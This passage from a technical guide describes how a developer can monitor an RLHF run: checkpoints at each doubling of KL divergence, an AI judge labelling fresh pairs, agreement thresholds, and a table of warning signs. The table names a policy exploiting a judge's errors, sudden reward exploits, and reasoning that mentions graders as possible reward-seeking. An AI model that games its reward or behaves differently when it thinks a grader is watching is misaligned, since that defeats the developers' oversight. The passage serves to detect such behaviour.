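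The developer can run more expensive checks only when the KL divergence has doubled since the last one. If the scaling law holds and the run passes the peak, saving a checkpoint at each doubling guarantees that one of them comes within 2% of the best possible gain. At each check, the AI judge labels 1,000 fresh pairs from the current policy, for about a dollar, and the developer computes how often the reward model agrees. The developer should exclude pairs that the judge rates as close, with soft labels between 0.35 and 0.65, because the policy's answers grow more alike during training, which would by itself lower agreement. People, or a judge from an unrelated model family, also compare 400 of the policy's answers with those from the previous checkpoint.

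| Observation | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's agreement with the AI judge falls by five points or more | Staleness | Label fresh pairs and refit |
| Agreement holds, but the outside comparison drops to 45% or less | The policy exploits the judge's errors | Return to the previous checkpoint and change the judge or its instruction |
| The reward and one surface feature rise together, and quality is flat | A bias towards length, format or a phrase | Read the answers, then add pairs that vary only that feature |
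| The reward climbs suddenly along with the KL divergence | A newly found exploit | Stop and read the highest-scoring answers |
| Written reasoning begins to mention graders | Possible reward-seeking | Test with changed beliefs about the grader; don't rely on refitting |

With 1,000 counted pairs and agreement near 70%, a drop of five percentage points is more than twice the standard error of the difference. With 400 comparisons, 45% is two standard errors below 50%. Smaller changes justify drawing another sample before making a decision.

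The checkpoint with the highest reward shouldn't automatically become the final model. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints with high rewards on validation prompts, had a language model compare each with the SFT model, and read roughly a dozen answers themselves before choosing one.
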